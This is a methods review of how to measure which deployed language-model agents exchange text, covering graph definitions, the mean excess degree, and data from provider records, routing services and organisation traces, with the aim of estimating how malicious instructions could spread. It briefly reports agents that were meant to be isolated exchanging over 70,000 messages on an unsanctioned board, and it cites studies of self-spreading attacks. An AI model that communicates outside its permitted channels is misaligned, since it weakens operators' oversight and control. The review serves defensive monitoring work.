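# Measuring who contacts whom among deployed language-model agents: data sources and methods

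## Specify what counts as an agent, a contact and a degree

The contact graph of language-model agents is the network they form by passing text to one another. An agent is a language model equipped with tools that let it act, such as running code, calling services or sending messages. People use agents to write software, sort email and answer customers, and some of the text an agent reads comes from other agents. An error or a malicious instruction in one agent's output can therefore enter another agent's input and spread further. How far it spreads depends partly on how readily agents act on what they read and partly on the shape of the graph, which nobody has observed in full.

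A contact is an event through which text from one agent can reach another, under a stated definition. There are three main routes:

- **Direct message.** One agent writes to another or hands it a task.
- **Shared store.** One agent writes to an inbox, a document index or a wiki, and another reads it later. Neither need know that the other exists.
- **Common tool server.** A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. Two agents that call the same server both receive whatever it returns, and sometimes that includes text the other agent left there.

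*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists messages, shared files, tool outputs and writable services among the ways text passes between agents, including agents working on unrelated tasks. A data store can become a channel even if nobody designed it as one. For example, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

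### Degree, and why the tail matters

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a contact graph the nodes are agents and the links are contacts within a stated period. An agent's degree, k, is the number of distinct agents with which it has contact, so fifty messages to one partner still give a degree of 1. The degree distribution, p_k, is the share of agents that have each degree. Angle brackets stand for an average over all agents:

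⟨k⟩ = Σ k p_k  and  ⟨k²⟩ = Σ k² p_k

From these two averages comes the mean excess degree, the quantity that most of the later methods try to recover:

κ = ⟨k(k−1)⟩ / ⟨k⟩ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩ − 1

κ is the average number of further contacts of an agent reached by following a link. Anything that travels along links reaches agents in proportion to their degree, because an agent with 100 contacts is at the end of 100 links. An agent of degree k reached this way has k − 1 other contacts. If each contact passes an error on with probability T, every newly affected agent affects Tκ others on average, and the error can keep spreading once Tκ exceeds 1. Newman derived this threshold, T = 1/κ, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* for diseases that nobody catches twice. Because κ depends on the square of the degree, a few hubs (agents with far more contacts than is typical) can determine its value.

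Two invented populations of a million agents, both with a mean degree of 10, show why it is important to measure the tail of the distribution. In the first, every agent has exactly 10 contacts, so κ is 9 and an error needs about an 11% chance of passing at each contact to keep spreading. In the second, 99% of agents have 5 contacts and 1% are hubs with 505, so κ is 256.5 and the error needs only about a 0.4% chance. Someone who measured the 99% perfectly but missed the hubs would report a mean degree of 5 and a κ of 4, understating the mean by a factor of two and κ by a factor of more than sixty.

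Modellers without a measured distribution have to assume one. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks, gives every agent the same average number of contacts, five, and multiplies that by the chance of success per contact to get a reproduction number. But a mean of five is compatible with any κ from 4 upwards, so the published reproduction numbers are uncertain for the same reason.

Hubs also matter for processes that don't resemble the spread of disease. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to settle on the same word, following response rules extracted from four language models. They then planted a minority that always insisted on a rival word. On the network with the widest spread of degrees, the median share of the population needed to overturn the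 established word was 3% when the minority occupied the hubs, 16% when it was placed at random, and 35% when it occupied the positions with the fewest contacts. The researchers conclude that a safety assessment requires a map of who interacts with whom.

κ is not the whole story. Newman's formula holds for large networks that are random in every respect except their degrees, and groups of agents that mostly talk among themselves break that assumption. It also takes for granted that an affected agent, once clean, stays clean. An operator who resets an agent but leaves the bad note in the shared store has no such guarantee. For the case in which nodes can relapse, *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) shows that the threshold falls to zero on any network whose largest degree keeps growing with its size, even where κ stays finite. The single best-connected node then matters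 more than any average. This makes the tail more important still, and harder to summarise in one number.

### Choose the node

Anyone measuring contact between agents must first decide what the nodes and links are and how long to observe them. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review of studies of human communication, treats these decisions as substantive because a finding may reflect the definitions rather than the system. Agents, the nodes here, have no agreed definition, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which adopts one close to the definition above. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) defines an agent as a prompted model of a specified base model. Read literally, that definition would count a thousand simultaneous copies of one prompt on one model as a single agent.

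There are at least five candidates:

- A **session** is one continuous piece of work, from the opening instruction to the end. Text has its effect inside a session, so this is the closest thing to a unit of exposure.
- A **running instance** is a process that may go through many sessions and carry memory from one to the next.
- A **configuration** is a model together with its prompt and tools. Copies of one configuration probably share the same weaknesses.
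- An **account** is an identity on a platform or service.
- A **human operator** is the person or organisation behind one or more accounts.

The available data often determine the choice. Anthropic could group requests into sessions for Claude Code, its own coding agent. It had no reliable way to do this for customers who call its models through the public programming interface, so it analysed their tool calls individually. Under the draft specification in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture*, every request is self-contained, so a tool server also cannot count sessions from the protocol alone.

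The choice of what counts as an agent can change the size of the population by orders of magnitude. Moltbook, a social platform for agents that opened in January 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database exposed and counted only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents (*Hacking Moltbook*). In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) counted 6,159 accounts that posted or commented in the first three and a half days. The reply graph has 5,981 nodes because Holtz left out 178 accounts that had posted but neither commented nor received a reply.

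Merging nodes also changes the shape of the graph in ways that are easy to misread. Aguiar, Chodrow and Ugander (2025), in *The illusion of households as entities in social networks*, mapped the same villages in southern India twice, with individuals as nodes and then with households. Well-connected individuals tended to know each other, but among households the tendency was mostly the reverse. They also proved a result that applies directly to agents and their operators. If any two individuals in a random graph have a link with probability p, and individuals are merged into groups at random, then groups of sizes a and b have a link with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(ab). The result is still a plain random graph if all groups are the same size, but large groups become hubs if sizes differ.

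If the chance p of a link between any two agents is 0.1%, for instance, two operators who run one agent each have a 0.1% chance of a link, while an operator with 100 agents has a 9.5% chance of a link to any given single-agent operator. The larger operator looks like a hub only because it runs more agents, each of which is no more likely than any other to form a link. Whether it should count as a hub for a given purpose depends on how its agents interact with each other. Aguiar and colleagues advise asking, among other things, whether information that reaches one member of a group actually reaches the rest. For agents, that usually depends on their technical setup. Instances can reasonably count as one node if they share a memory or a workspace, but should not if they share only a billing address.

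### Choose the link, its direction and its weight

A link can record that contact was possible or that it happened. Newman makes this distinction for disease, separating the people someone might infect from the meetings that take place. Wu and colleagues show how much the set of possible contacts depends on settings that few people look at. They used mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, to start two separate containers (isolated software environments) with its default configuration, ran a small service in one, and read it from the other. Three newly generated markers arrived intact. The same kind of direct read failed in Harbor, an evaluation tool that gives each project its own network. The mini-SWE-agent test involved no model, so it shows that text could pass between the containers, but not whether agents would send any. A graph of possible contacts therefore gives an upper limit on exposure,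 while a graph of actual contacts describes one period and can change as soon as an agent finds a route that was already open.

Tool servers need an extra decision, because "the same server" can mean the same software or the same running program. Under stdio, one of the two standard ways to connect in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the agent's own machine launches the server as a subprocess, so two agents with the same package installed run separate copies. A malicious update to the package would reach both agents, but text from one would not reach the other unless the copies write to a shared database. A remote server that many agents call over the network, however, can hold text from one caller and return it to the next.

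Direction matters because text often flows one way. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review, notes that computer viruses normally spread over directed networks, unlike most human diseases. Studies draw their arrows differently. In *MOC* (2026), a paper on the design of multi-agent systems, an arrow from one agent to another shows the direction in which information flows. Holtz draws an arrow from the account that replies to the account it replies to. A reply implies that the replier had the other account's text, so text certainly moved in the opposite direction to Holtz's arrow. It is less clear whether the reply reached the original author, because 93.5% of comments drew no reply.

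The direction of contact affects which accounts count as dangerous. In Holtz's graph, the mean numbers of arrows in and out are both 11.7, necessarily equal because every arrow has two ends. But the medians are 6 in and 1 out, because a few accounts replied to a great many others. If the graph is read as a map of text flow, those prolific repliers are the most exposed to other agents' text, and the accounts that many others answered are the best placed to spread something. An undirected degree counts both kinds of contact together, so it doesn't distinguish these roles.

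For a directed graph, the counterpart of κ is ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k_in⟩, where an agent receives text from k_in agents and sends text to k_out agents. This is because, as before, text reaches an agent in proportion to k_in and leaves along k_out links. An agent that reads from thousands of others but writes to none adds nothing to the numerator.

Weight is the amount of contact on a link, such as the number of messages. Discarding it means treating one message and a hundred as equally risky. If each message has an independent 1% chance of passing on an error, the chance of transmission is 1% for one message and 63% for a hundred. Newman shows that the average probability of transmission across a link, T, is enough if link strength varies independently of everything else. It would not be enough if, for example, hubs had many contacts but only brief ones. Keeping the message counts takes little effort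 and lets someone check whether Newman's condition holds.

### Choose the time window

Degrees grow with the length of observation. Krings, Karsai and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of time window size and placement*, studied this in six months of mobile phone records from Belgium, covering 2.1 million customers and over 170 million calls. About 30 days of records included 90% of the customers in the full record, but capturing 90% of the links took about 149 days, and the average degree was still rising at the end. Short windows over-represented strong ties inside tight clusters. The shape of the degree distribution, once rescaled by its mean, stabilised within a week or two. Krings and colleagues conclude that no single window gives the true network.

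The stable shape is somewhat reassuring for anyone studying the tail, but it does not keep κ constant. If all degrees grow by the same factor, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ grows by that factor too, and κ grows with it. A value of κ is therefore close to meaningless unless the window is reported with it.

As the window gets longer, the mean degree may not grow for agents as it does for phone customers. In Claude Code the median turn, the stretch of work between a user's input and the agent's stop, lasts about 45 seconds. With sessions as nodes, a longer window mostly adds new nodes, and the mean degree may hardly change. With accounts as nodes, the growth probably looks more like the phone data. For questions about spread, the epidemic model suggests setting the window to the time an agent, or a note in a store, stays affected before somebody cleans it up. That might be minutes for a session and months for a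 wiki page.

### Five agents, three graphs

Suppose five agents, A to E, do the following in one afternoon. A sends a message to B. B writes a note to a shared store. C, D and E read the note. A and E both call the same tool server.

Counting only direct messages gives one link, A–B. Also counting read-after-write, where one agent reads what another wrote, adds B–C, B–D and B–E, for a total of four. Linking every pair of agents that use the same resource instead adds six links from the store (all pairs among B, C, D and E) and one from the tool server (A–E) to the direct-message link, for a total of eight.

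| Rule for a link | Links | Degree of A | B | C | D | E | ⟨k⟩ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Messages and read-after-write | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Messages and all users of a shared resource | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.38 |

The events are the same in every row, but E's contacts rise from none to one and then to four. That ties E with B for the most contacts of the five agents, although no other agent is known to have read anything E wrote. Under read-after-write, B receives text from one agent and passes text to three, and no other agent does both. The directed counterpart of κ is 0.75, half the undirected figure.

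An agent's degree also depends on which agents the study includes. *Effects of missing data in social networks* describes the rules for whom to include as a major problem in network research. In the example, if the measurer works for a company that runs only A, B and C, then D and E are left out and B's degree under read-after-write falls from 4 to 2.

The right rule depends on the question. Counting direct messages suits questions about delegation, meaning which agents instruct which others and whether the permissions for doing so make sense, but it badly understates exposure wherever agents work through shared documents. Read-after-write is the best default for measuring how far an error could travel, because each link marks text that actually passed from one agent to another. It requires timestamps, since a read that comes before the write is not a contact, and a record of which version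 of the document the reader saw. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulates assistants that exchange files, handles this by representing agents and document versions as separate nodes, with arrows from each agent to the versions it writes and from each version to the agents that read it.

Linking all users of a shared resource is suited to studying a different risk, that the resource itself becomes malicious or fails. This rule links C and D even though neither wrote anything, so it is wrong for tracking text passed between them but appropriate if someone has tampered with the store. However, it produces too many links when a resource is popular. A tool server with 10,000 users, such as a currency converter, yields almost 50 million links and gives every user a degree of at least 9,999, which makes them all hubs. For studying this risk, it is better to keep the resource as a node and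 count its users.

Keeping resources as nodes also lets the analyst derive any of the three graphs later, whereas the resource nodes can't be recovered from a list of agent pairs. *The why, how, and when of representations for complex systems* (2020) used a year of computer science co-authorships to compare ways of representing group contact. Different representations agreed fairly well on an author's degree when the author had many links, and rather poorly when the author had few.

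Few sources contain all the data these definitions require. Many contain only marginal totals, which are counts for one agent or resource that don't identify its counterparts. An example is the download count of a tool server in a registry (a public list from which people install such servers). Even a source that records links may capture each contact only with some probability, a loss known as thinning. Simulations avoid both problems. For example, *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) gives complete in- and out-degrees, both heavy-tailed, but for an invented population.

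| Kind of source | Nodes | Links | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers' records | In part: sessions in own products, single calls elsewhere | In part | Yes |
| Logs of organisations that run agents | Yes, own agents | Yes, where logged | Yes |
| Registries | Tool servers and add-ons, not agents | No | Yes |
| Public agent platforms | Active accounts | Public replies | Yes |
| Simulations | All, invented | All, invented | Yes |

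## Use the request records of model providers

An agent sends a request to its model each time it decides what to do next. If the model runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the provider handles all the text that the model reads and writes. Providers handle text from more unrelated agents than any other kind of organisation, so their records are an obvious place to look for contacts. But a request does not identify the sender and recipient of a message between agents, so the provider has to infer them.

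### From requests to links

When an agent answers a shop's email, the shop's software first sends the model provider a request with an account key, a system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), definitions of the tools the agent may use, and the conversation so far. The model replies with a tool call, for instance to read the inbox. The shop's software runs the tool and sends a second request, which repeats the first and adds the email. By the end, the provider has the text of the email, the reply the model drafted, and the time of each step.

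Each request repeats the session's history because the model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents treats the list of messages at the end of a run as the complete transcript. A single request late in a session can therefore contain most of that session's contacts. To turn these contacts into links, the provider must work out which requests form a session, which sessions belong to the same agent, and who the other party to each message was.

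The natural way to find sessions is to check whether a request begins with the whole of an earlier request plus the model's reply. If it does, the two probably belong to the same session. But as of February 2026, Anthropic could not reliably group requests to its public programming interface (API) into sessions, because it had only a limited view of how customers build their agents.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which covers 178,799 sessions that real applications ran in a single day, points to some likely obstacles. Sessions often paused for minutes or hours between steps, so a long gap does not mark the end of one. Applications also made auxiliary calls to the model, which need not share the opening of the main conversation. Chang and colleagues recommend compressing old tool results to save space, which would rewrite the history and break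 the match. Parallel copies of an agent cause the opposite error, because their separate sessions share an opening.

These errors change the degree distribution. Suppose every session has 10 contacts, so κ is 9. If the provider wrongly splits each session into two with 5 contacts each, κ falls to 4. If it instead merges sessions in pairs, and the two sessions in each pair share no contacts, κ rises to 19.

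Sessions can be hard to assign to agents because one account may cover thousands of them. The system prompt is a better indicator of an agent's configuration than the account is, but many prompts include the date or the user's name and so differ from one session to the next.

The hardest step is probably recognising whether an agent's counterpart is a person or another agent, since messages from either can arrive in the same part of a request. The software company SoluTerminal (2026) reported in *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* that 57% of its spending on Claude in one week of November went on turns started by messages from other agents, and about 20% on turns started by people. This is one company's account of its own unusual workload, but it shows how large the agent-to-agent share can be. SoluTerminal knew what had started each turn, whereas a provider has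 to guess from the text. Anthropic found that its own classifier sometimes detected a human where there was none.

### What Anthropic's study measured

Anthropic's February study is still the most informative published use of such records. It combines two datasets with opposite strengths. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, made by thousands of customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. The other contains whole Claude Code sessions.

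For the API sample, Claude rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and classified whether a human was involved, based on the call, its system prompt and the conversation history. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because of errors in Claude's classifications.

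Whole sessions made it possible to study sequences. The longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 prior sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These figures are relevant to how long an agent may act on a bad input before anyone checks, which affects the chance of transmission, T. They don't show who receives the agent's output.

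| | Public API sample | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single tool call with its context | Whole session |
| Customers | Thousands, in many fields | Users of one product, mostly for software |
| Order of actions across requests | Not recoverable | Recoverable |
| Published measures | Field, risk, autonomy, safeguards | Turn length, approvals, interruptions |
| Published count of contacts | None | None |

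The 50% share for software is a share of calls, and software's share of tasks may be much smaller. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so its sample over-represents deployments that make many of them, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. If coding agents make ten times as many calls per task as other agents, half of all calls corresponds to only 9% of tasks. This size-biased sampling favors more active agents, but activity is a poor guide to degree. An agent that edits a private file 200 times makes 200 calls and has no contacts, while one that posts a single note to a busy wiki may have hundreds.

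Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. It could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data were evaluations. In a contact graph, simulated activity would create links to agents that don't exist, because a test can supply a fake inbox of messages from invented colleagues. Tests also tend to reuse their materials, so the same fake message may appear under many accounts and look like a hub.

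### A routing service sees more providers and less text

A customer who uses models from several companies can send every request through a routing service, which forwards it to the chosen provider. One such service, OpenRouter, offers over 300 models from more than 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of billions of requests, totalling over 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process).

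The researchers had only metadata, which included the time of each request, the model and provider, the number of tokens, and details such as whether the model had called a tool. They had no prompts or replies, so they could not use any method that relies on text to find a counterpart. The study gives the share of tokens in requests that ended in a tool call, but not which tools the models called.

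OpenRouter got its information about content by running an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The average prompt had grown to over 6,000 tokens, so the classifier would typically read around 4% of it. An agent's request often opens with the system prompt, and a message from another agent would usually come later.

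By late 2025 programming made up over half of the tokens, up from about 11% at the start of the year. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so half of the tokens corresponds to perhaps 20–25% of requests. The token share therefore shouldn't be read as confirming Anthropic's figure, even though the two look similar. Neither study gives the share of agents that write software.

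OpenRouter could learn much more than the study did. Its servers handle the text in transit, so it could in principle follow a message from an agent on one provider's model to an agent on another's, but its privacy commitments prevent this. Even without them, it would miss agents whose operators run models on their own machines, because those agents send no requests to a central service. Aubakirova and colleagues note that small models are especially often run this way.

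### Subagents within a provider's own product

Subagents are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. They are the easiest contacts for a provider to count if its own product creates them. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes how subagents work for agents that Anthropic hosts. The lead agent and its subagents each have their own thread and history. A session can have at most 25 subagent threads at a time, and subagents can't have subagents of their own. The lead agent can also write a program that runs many more agents in the background and passes results between them.

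The record of each thread solves most of the problems described above, because nobody has to infer the sessions, the agents or the link between them. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, an earlier version of the documentation, the record has a field for the parent thread. Anthropic's technical reference shows that it also contains the model, an identifier for the agent's configuration, and the name and web address of each MCP server.

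The resulting graph needs careful interpretation, though. If a lead agent directs 25 subagents and only direct messages count, the lead has a degree of 25 and each subagent a degree of 1. The mean degree is about 1.9 and κ is 12. In a large random network, that κ would suggest that errors spread easily, but here an error can reach at most 26 agents because no link leaves the group. The maximum degree also depends partly on a product setting that Anthropic could change at any time.

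The thread records also omit contact through files. All agents in a session share a filesystem, so one subagent can read what another wrote without a message passing between them. If all the agents read one another's files, each would have 25 contacts and κ would be 24. Full session logs can be used to recover these links. *Transect* (2026) matched file reads to earlier writes by other agents in one multi-agent evaluation and found 922 matches across 131 sessions, of which 346 connected one subagent to another. A provider could presumably run the same analysis on the agents it hosts.

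Published studies of providers' products haven't gone this far. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people into nine kinds of work, including the orchestration of other agents or automated pipelines. Orchestration and testing together made up 5% of sessions. Each session received only one label, so a session that used ten subagents to fix a bug would count as fixing, and the share of sessions that used subagents could be much higher. The study also left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. That is the kind of use in which software, rather than people, is most likely to start most of the agents.

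*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, reports how many agents people run at once in Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. It counted turns in different threads that overlapped for at least 30 seconds. In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time, while 28.6% of users at OpenAI had five or more at some point. Codex threads run in largely independent workspaces, so five simultaneous agents may have no contact with each other. The figures therefore help estimate how many agents one operator has, but not an agent's degree in the contact network.

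### Identical text in different accounts

When an agent at one company writes to an agent at another and both use the same provider, the same words appear in the provider's records first as output from one account and then as input to the other. The provider could store a short fingerprint of each passage its models generate and search later inputs for matches. The order of the output and the matching input would show which agent contacted the other.

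Text recurs often enough for matching to find it. In the records of one search application that Chang and colleagues studied, 27% of distinct queries occurred more than once, and these made up 67.3% of all searches. In another application, 24% of distinct web addresses accounted for 64% of page fetches. The researchers wanted to save money by storing results, but this repetition also makes text matching less reliable. Many agents read the same popular pages, so two agents may share a passage that neither of them wrote. Counting only text that one agent generated before another received it removes much of this problem, but not cases where the first agent was quoting.

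Agents also produce identical text independently. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A provider that treated the shared name as evidence of contact could record up to 153 false links between those agents. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more because their instructions and models differ.

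Matching longer passages produces fewer false links, but a million messages form about 500 billion pairs. Even if two unrelated messages had only a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, there would be around 500 false links. Matching also misses messages that are summarised, translated or reworded on the way. A provider would need to measure both kinds of error, for example by sending known messages between test accounts.

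### Named tool servers

Providers can also count the agents that use each tool server, without finding a counterpart, since the server itself can be a node. For the agents that Anthropic hosts, the web address in the thread record identifies the server. These servers are remote, so text can pass between the agents that call them. For other agents, the provider may have only the name and description of each tool, and two customers' tools named "search" can run entirely different programs.

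OpenAI's records can also be used to count users of skills, which are reusable instructions that Codex users can share. Johnston and colleagues matched skill use against OpenAI's catalogue and found that the share of active users who invoked at least one skill within a week rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March and June 2026. They published totals for broad categories, such as skills that come preinstalled. User counts for each named skill would be more useful here, because researchers could use them to identify which skills could affect many agents if somebody tampered with them.

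### What a single provider cannot see

Suppose a provider serves a share s of all agents, and agents choose their contacts without regard to provider. The provider then sees both ends of a fraction s² of the links, one end of 2s(1 − s), and neither end of (1 − s)². With a 40% share, it would have complete records for only 16% of links, see one end of another 48%, and miss the remaining 36%.

Agents in the same organisation often use the same provider, so the true share of complete links is probably higher. But the records would then over-represent links within organisations and under-represent links between them. This makes the gap more serious for some purposes, because links between organisations let an error pass from one group of agents to another.

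When a provider can see only one end of an exchange, it has the text that its customer's agent sent or received. It doesn't know which model the counterpart runs on, and often can't tell whether the counterpart is an agent. For example, a note that another provider's agent left in a shared store appears as an ordinary tool result. The provider also can't see what happens downstream. Anthropic notes that an agent that seems to act alone may have a human reviewing its work later, outside the provider's records. A filter might also delete a message before anyone reads it.

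For some agents, one provider's records don't cover even a single task. One research application that Chang and colleagues tested uses models from both Qwen and DeepSeek. If its operator called each developer's own service, neither developer would have a record of the whole session.

### What outsiders can obtain

No provider appears to have published a degree distribution, or a value of κ, for its customers' agents. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was still very uncertain about how agents interact at scale in the real world, and its evidence came mostly from its own experiments. Wijk and colleagues' message count is a rare published figure for contact between a provider's agents, but it covers only one incident.

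Outside researchers have begun to get some access. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations, and it released the aggregate results. The pilot included no data from Team, Enterprise or API accounts, where contacts between different companies' agents seem most likely.

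The closest thing to an open version of such records is *AgentLogs* (2026), which comes from the code-hosting platform GitHub. It contains prompts, reasoning and over 28 million tool calls, including calls to subagents, from agents working on public projects. Anyone can use it to practise the methods above. It doesn't include the agents' commits (saved changes to the code), so it is hard to establish that one agent read what another had written. Nearly all of its sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot.

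The best first request to a provider is probably for two counts on its hosted agents, the number of subagents per session and the number of agents per tool server. The provider already stores the data needed for both and can share the counts without releasing any text. Rules on minimum group sizes may still remove the rarest values, which probably include the largest hubs.

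## Use the logs of organisations that run agents

A company that runs its own agents knows much of what a model provider has to infer, including which agents it started and which mailboxes, document stores and tool servers they can reach. It can also follow a task that moves between models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that 59% of the deployed agents in its survey used more than one model, though not necessarily from different providers. But the evidence of contact is usually spread across several logs that weren't designed to be combined, and it doesn't cover what happens outside the company's own systems.

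### Turn spans into links

A trace is a linked record of the steps that carried out one task. Each step is a span, which has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and its trace's identifier. It also has the identifier of its parent, the span that started it, if it has one. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, the records that systems automatically keep of their own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardises how to record agents' steps.

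Suppose a customer complains to a shop's support agent about a faulty kettle. The support agent asks a refund agent to return the money. The refund agent does so and also writes a note in the shop's document index, warning that the whole batch is faulty. The trace starts with a span for the support agent's run. Under it is a span for the refund agent's run, and under that are spans for the payment and the note. The shop can extract the link between the two agents in four steps:

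1. Group the spans by trace identifier and attach each one to its parent.
2. Pick out the spans that mark an agent's run, which OpenTelemetry labels "invoke_agent".
3. From each of these, follow the parents upwards to the nearest run of a different agent, and record a link between the two.
4. Replace each run with the chosen kind of node, such as the agent's configuration, and merge duplicate links.

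The instruction travels down the link and the result usually travels back up, so text normally flows both ways.

If the two agents run in separate programs, the support agent's request has to carry the trace identifier and the identifier of the current span. The W3C Trace Context web standard puts both in a header, and the refund agent's program copies them into its own spans. If any service along the way drops the header, the refund agent starts a new trace, and both agents appear to have worked alone. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP now cover passing this header to tool servers, but not every MCP implementation follows them, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry.

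### Look for contacts between traces

Every span has at most one parent, so the agent runs in one trace form a tree. A tree of n runs has n − 1 links. If there are N runs in T traces, the whole graph has at most N − T links, and with runs as nodes its mean degree is at most

⟨k⟩ = 2(N − T) / N

This is below 2 however much the agents communicate. For 1,000 runs in 400 traces, it is 1.2. Merging runs into longer-lived nodes can raise the figure, but it can't add a link between two agents that never appeared in the same trace.

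Parent fields usually don't record contact through a shared store. For example, a shop's refund agent leaves a note about kettles in a shared store, and the next morning the purchasing agent reads it and cancels an order. The purchasing agent's task started separately, so its trace has a different identifier and no parent field connects it to the refund agent. If the traces record one other contact for the refund agent, they give it a degree of 1 when it should be 2. If fifty agents read the note, the degree should be 51, but the traces would still give 1. A graph built from parent fields alone is therefore most likely to miss the hubs that communicate through stores.

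Many companies also save money by keeping only a fraction of their traces. If a company keeps each trace with probability q, a link inside a single trace is recorded with probability q. A link between a writer's trace and a reader's trace is recorded only if both are kept, which has probability q². At q = 10%, the company would retain 10% of direct hand-offs but only 1% of contacts through stores.

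### Join the other logs

The missing links have to come from the systems that the agents share. Three kinds of log are especially useful:

| Log | Fields needed | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Sender, recipient, message identifier, time | Messages between agents' mailboxes |
| Document index | Account, document, version, read or write, time | Writes by one agent and later reads by another |
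| Tool gateway | Calling agent, server address, time | Each agent's use of each tool server |

A tool gateway is a program that routes calls from a company's agents to tool servers. Its log can supply the graph's resource nodes without guesswork about which server a tool name refers to. Wang notes that a gateway records only the traffic passing through it. Tools that run inside the agent's own program and calls that bypass the gateway need separate logging.

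The join often fails because a log doesn't identify the agent. If all of a company's agents log in to the document index through one service account, the index log records the time of each read but not which agent made it. The analyst then has to search the agents' traces for a tool call that names the same document at about the same time. This works when traffic is light, but the match is ambiguous when several agents open the same document within seconds of each other. Giving every agent its own credentials avoids the problem.

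### Match each read to the earlier writes

Once both logs are joined, the basic procedure is to link each reader to whoever wrote the version of the document that was current at the time of the read. This misses contacts when a document has several authors. For example, agent A writes a page at 10:00, B adds a line at 10:05, and C reads the page at 10:07. The procedure links C only to B, although C also received A's text. On a page with 30 contributors, it could miss up to 29 of the agents whose text C received. The analyst can avoid this by comparing successive versions to see whose text was still there when C opened the page.

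Searches cause a different error, because an agent that queries an index may receive passages from a dozen documents while the log contains only the query. Running the query again later won't reliably recover them, because the index will have changed, so the log needs to include the identifier and version of every document returned.

A company can avoid much of this work by storing the writer's trace and span identifiers with each version of a document. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to spans in other traces, so the span recording the purchasing agent's read could link directly to the one recording the refund agent's write.

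### What OpenTelemetry leaves unrecorded

Logs that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions may not be enough to build a usable graph, because a valid record can omit which agent ran. In the version from early 2026, the only fields that every record of an agent's run must contain are the operation name and the model provider's name. The identifiers of the agent, the conversation and the data source are required only when they apply or are available.

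Even when the identifiers are present, they may not match the node the analyst wants. The example agent identifier in the OpenTelemetry document is in the style of OpenAI's assistants. Those assistants were stored configurations, so parallel copies of one would share an identifier. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells customers in its documentation to give each agent a unique name and to put a conversation identifier on every span.

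But conversation identifiers can also merge agents. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal for the website software Drupal, describes a thread label that is identical for a parent agent's calls and its subagents' calls. Defining nodes by that label would combine a parent agent and all its subagents into one node and lose every link between them. Drupal stored the relation between calls separately, in tags without a documented format, so each monitoring tool had to derive the grouping independently.

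The text of messages is optional too. This is sensible for privacy, but without the text an analyst can't match what one agent wrote to what another read, and has to rely entirely on identifiers. The data-source identifier is only a partial substitute because it identifies the index but not the document.

Messages between agents that are already running may have no span of their own. Microsoft proposed a span for these messages, called "agent_to_agent_interaction", and another for managing an agent's memory. Wang's August 2026 summary of the conventions includes memory operations but no equivalent of the agent-to-agent span. If an agent sends a message through a chat tool, the trace may therefore contain only a call to that tool, with the recipient's name in the call's arguments if someone chose to record them.

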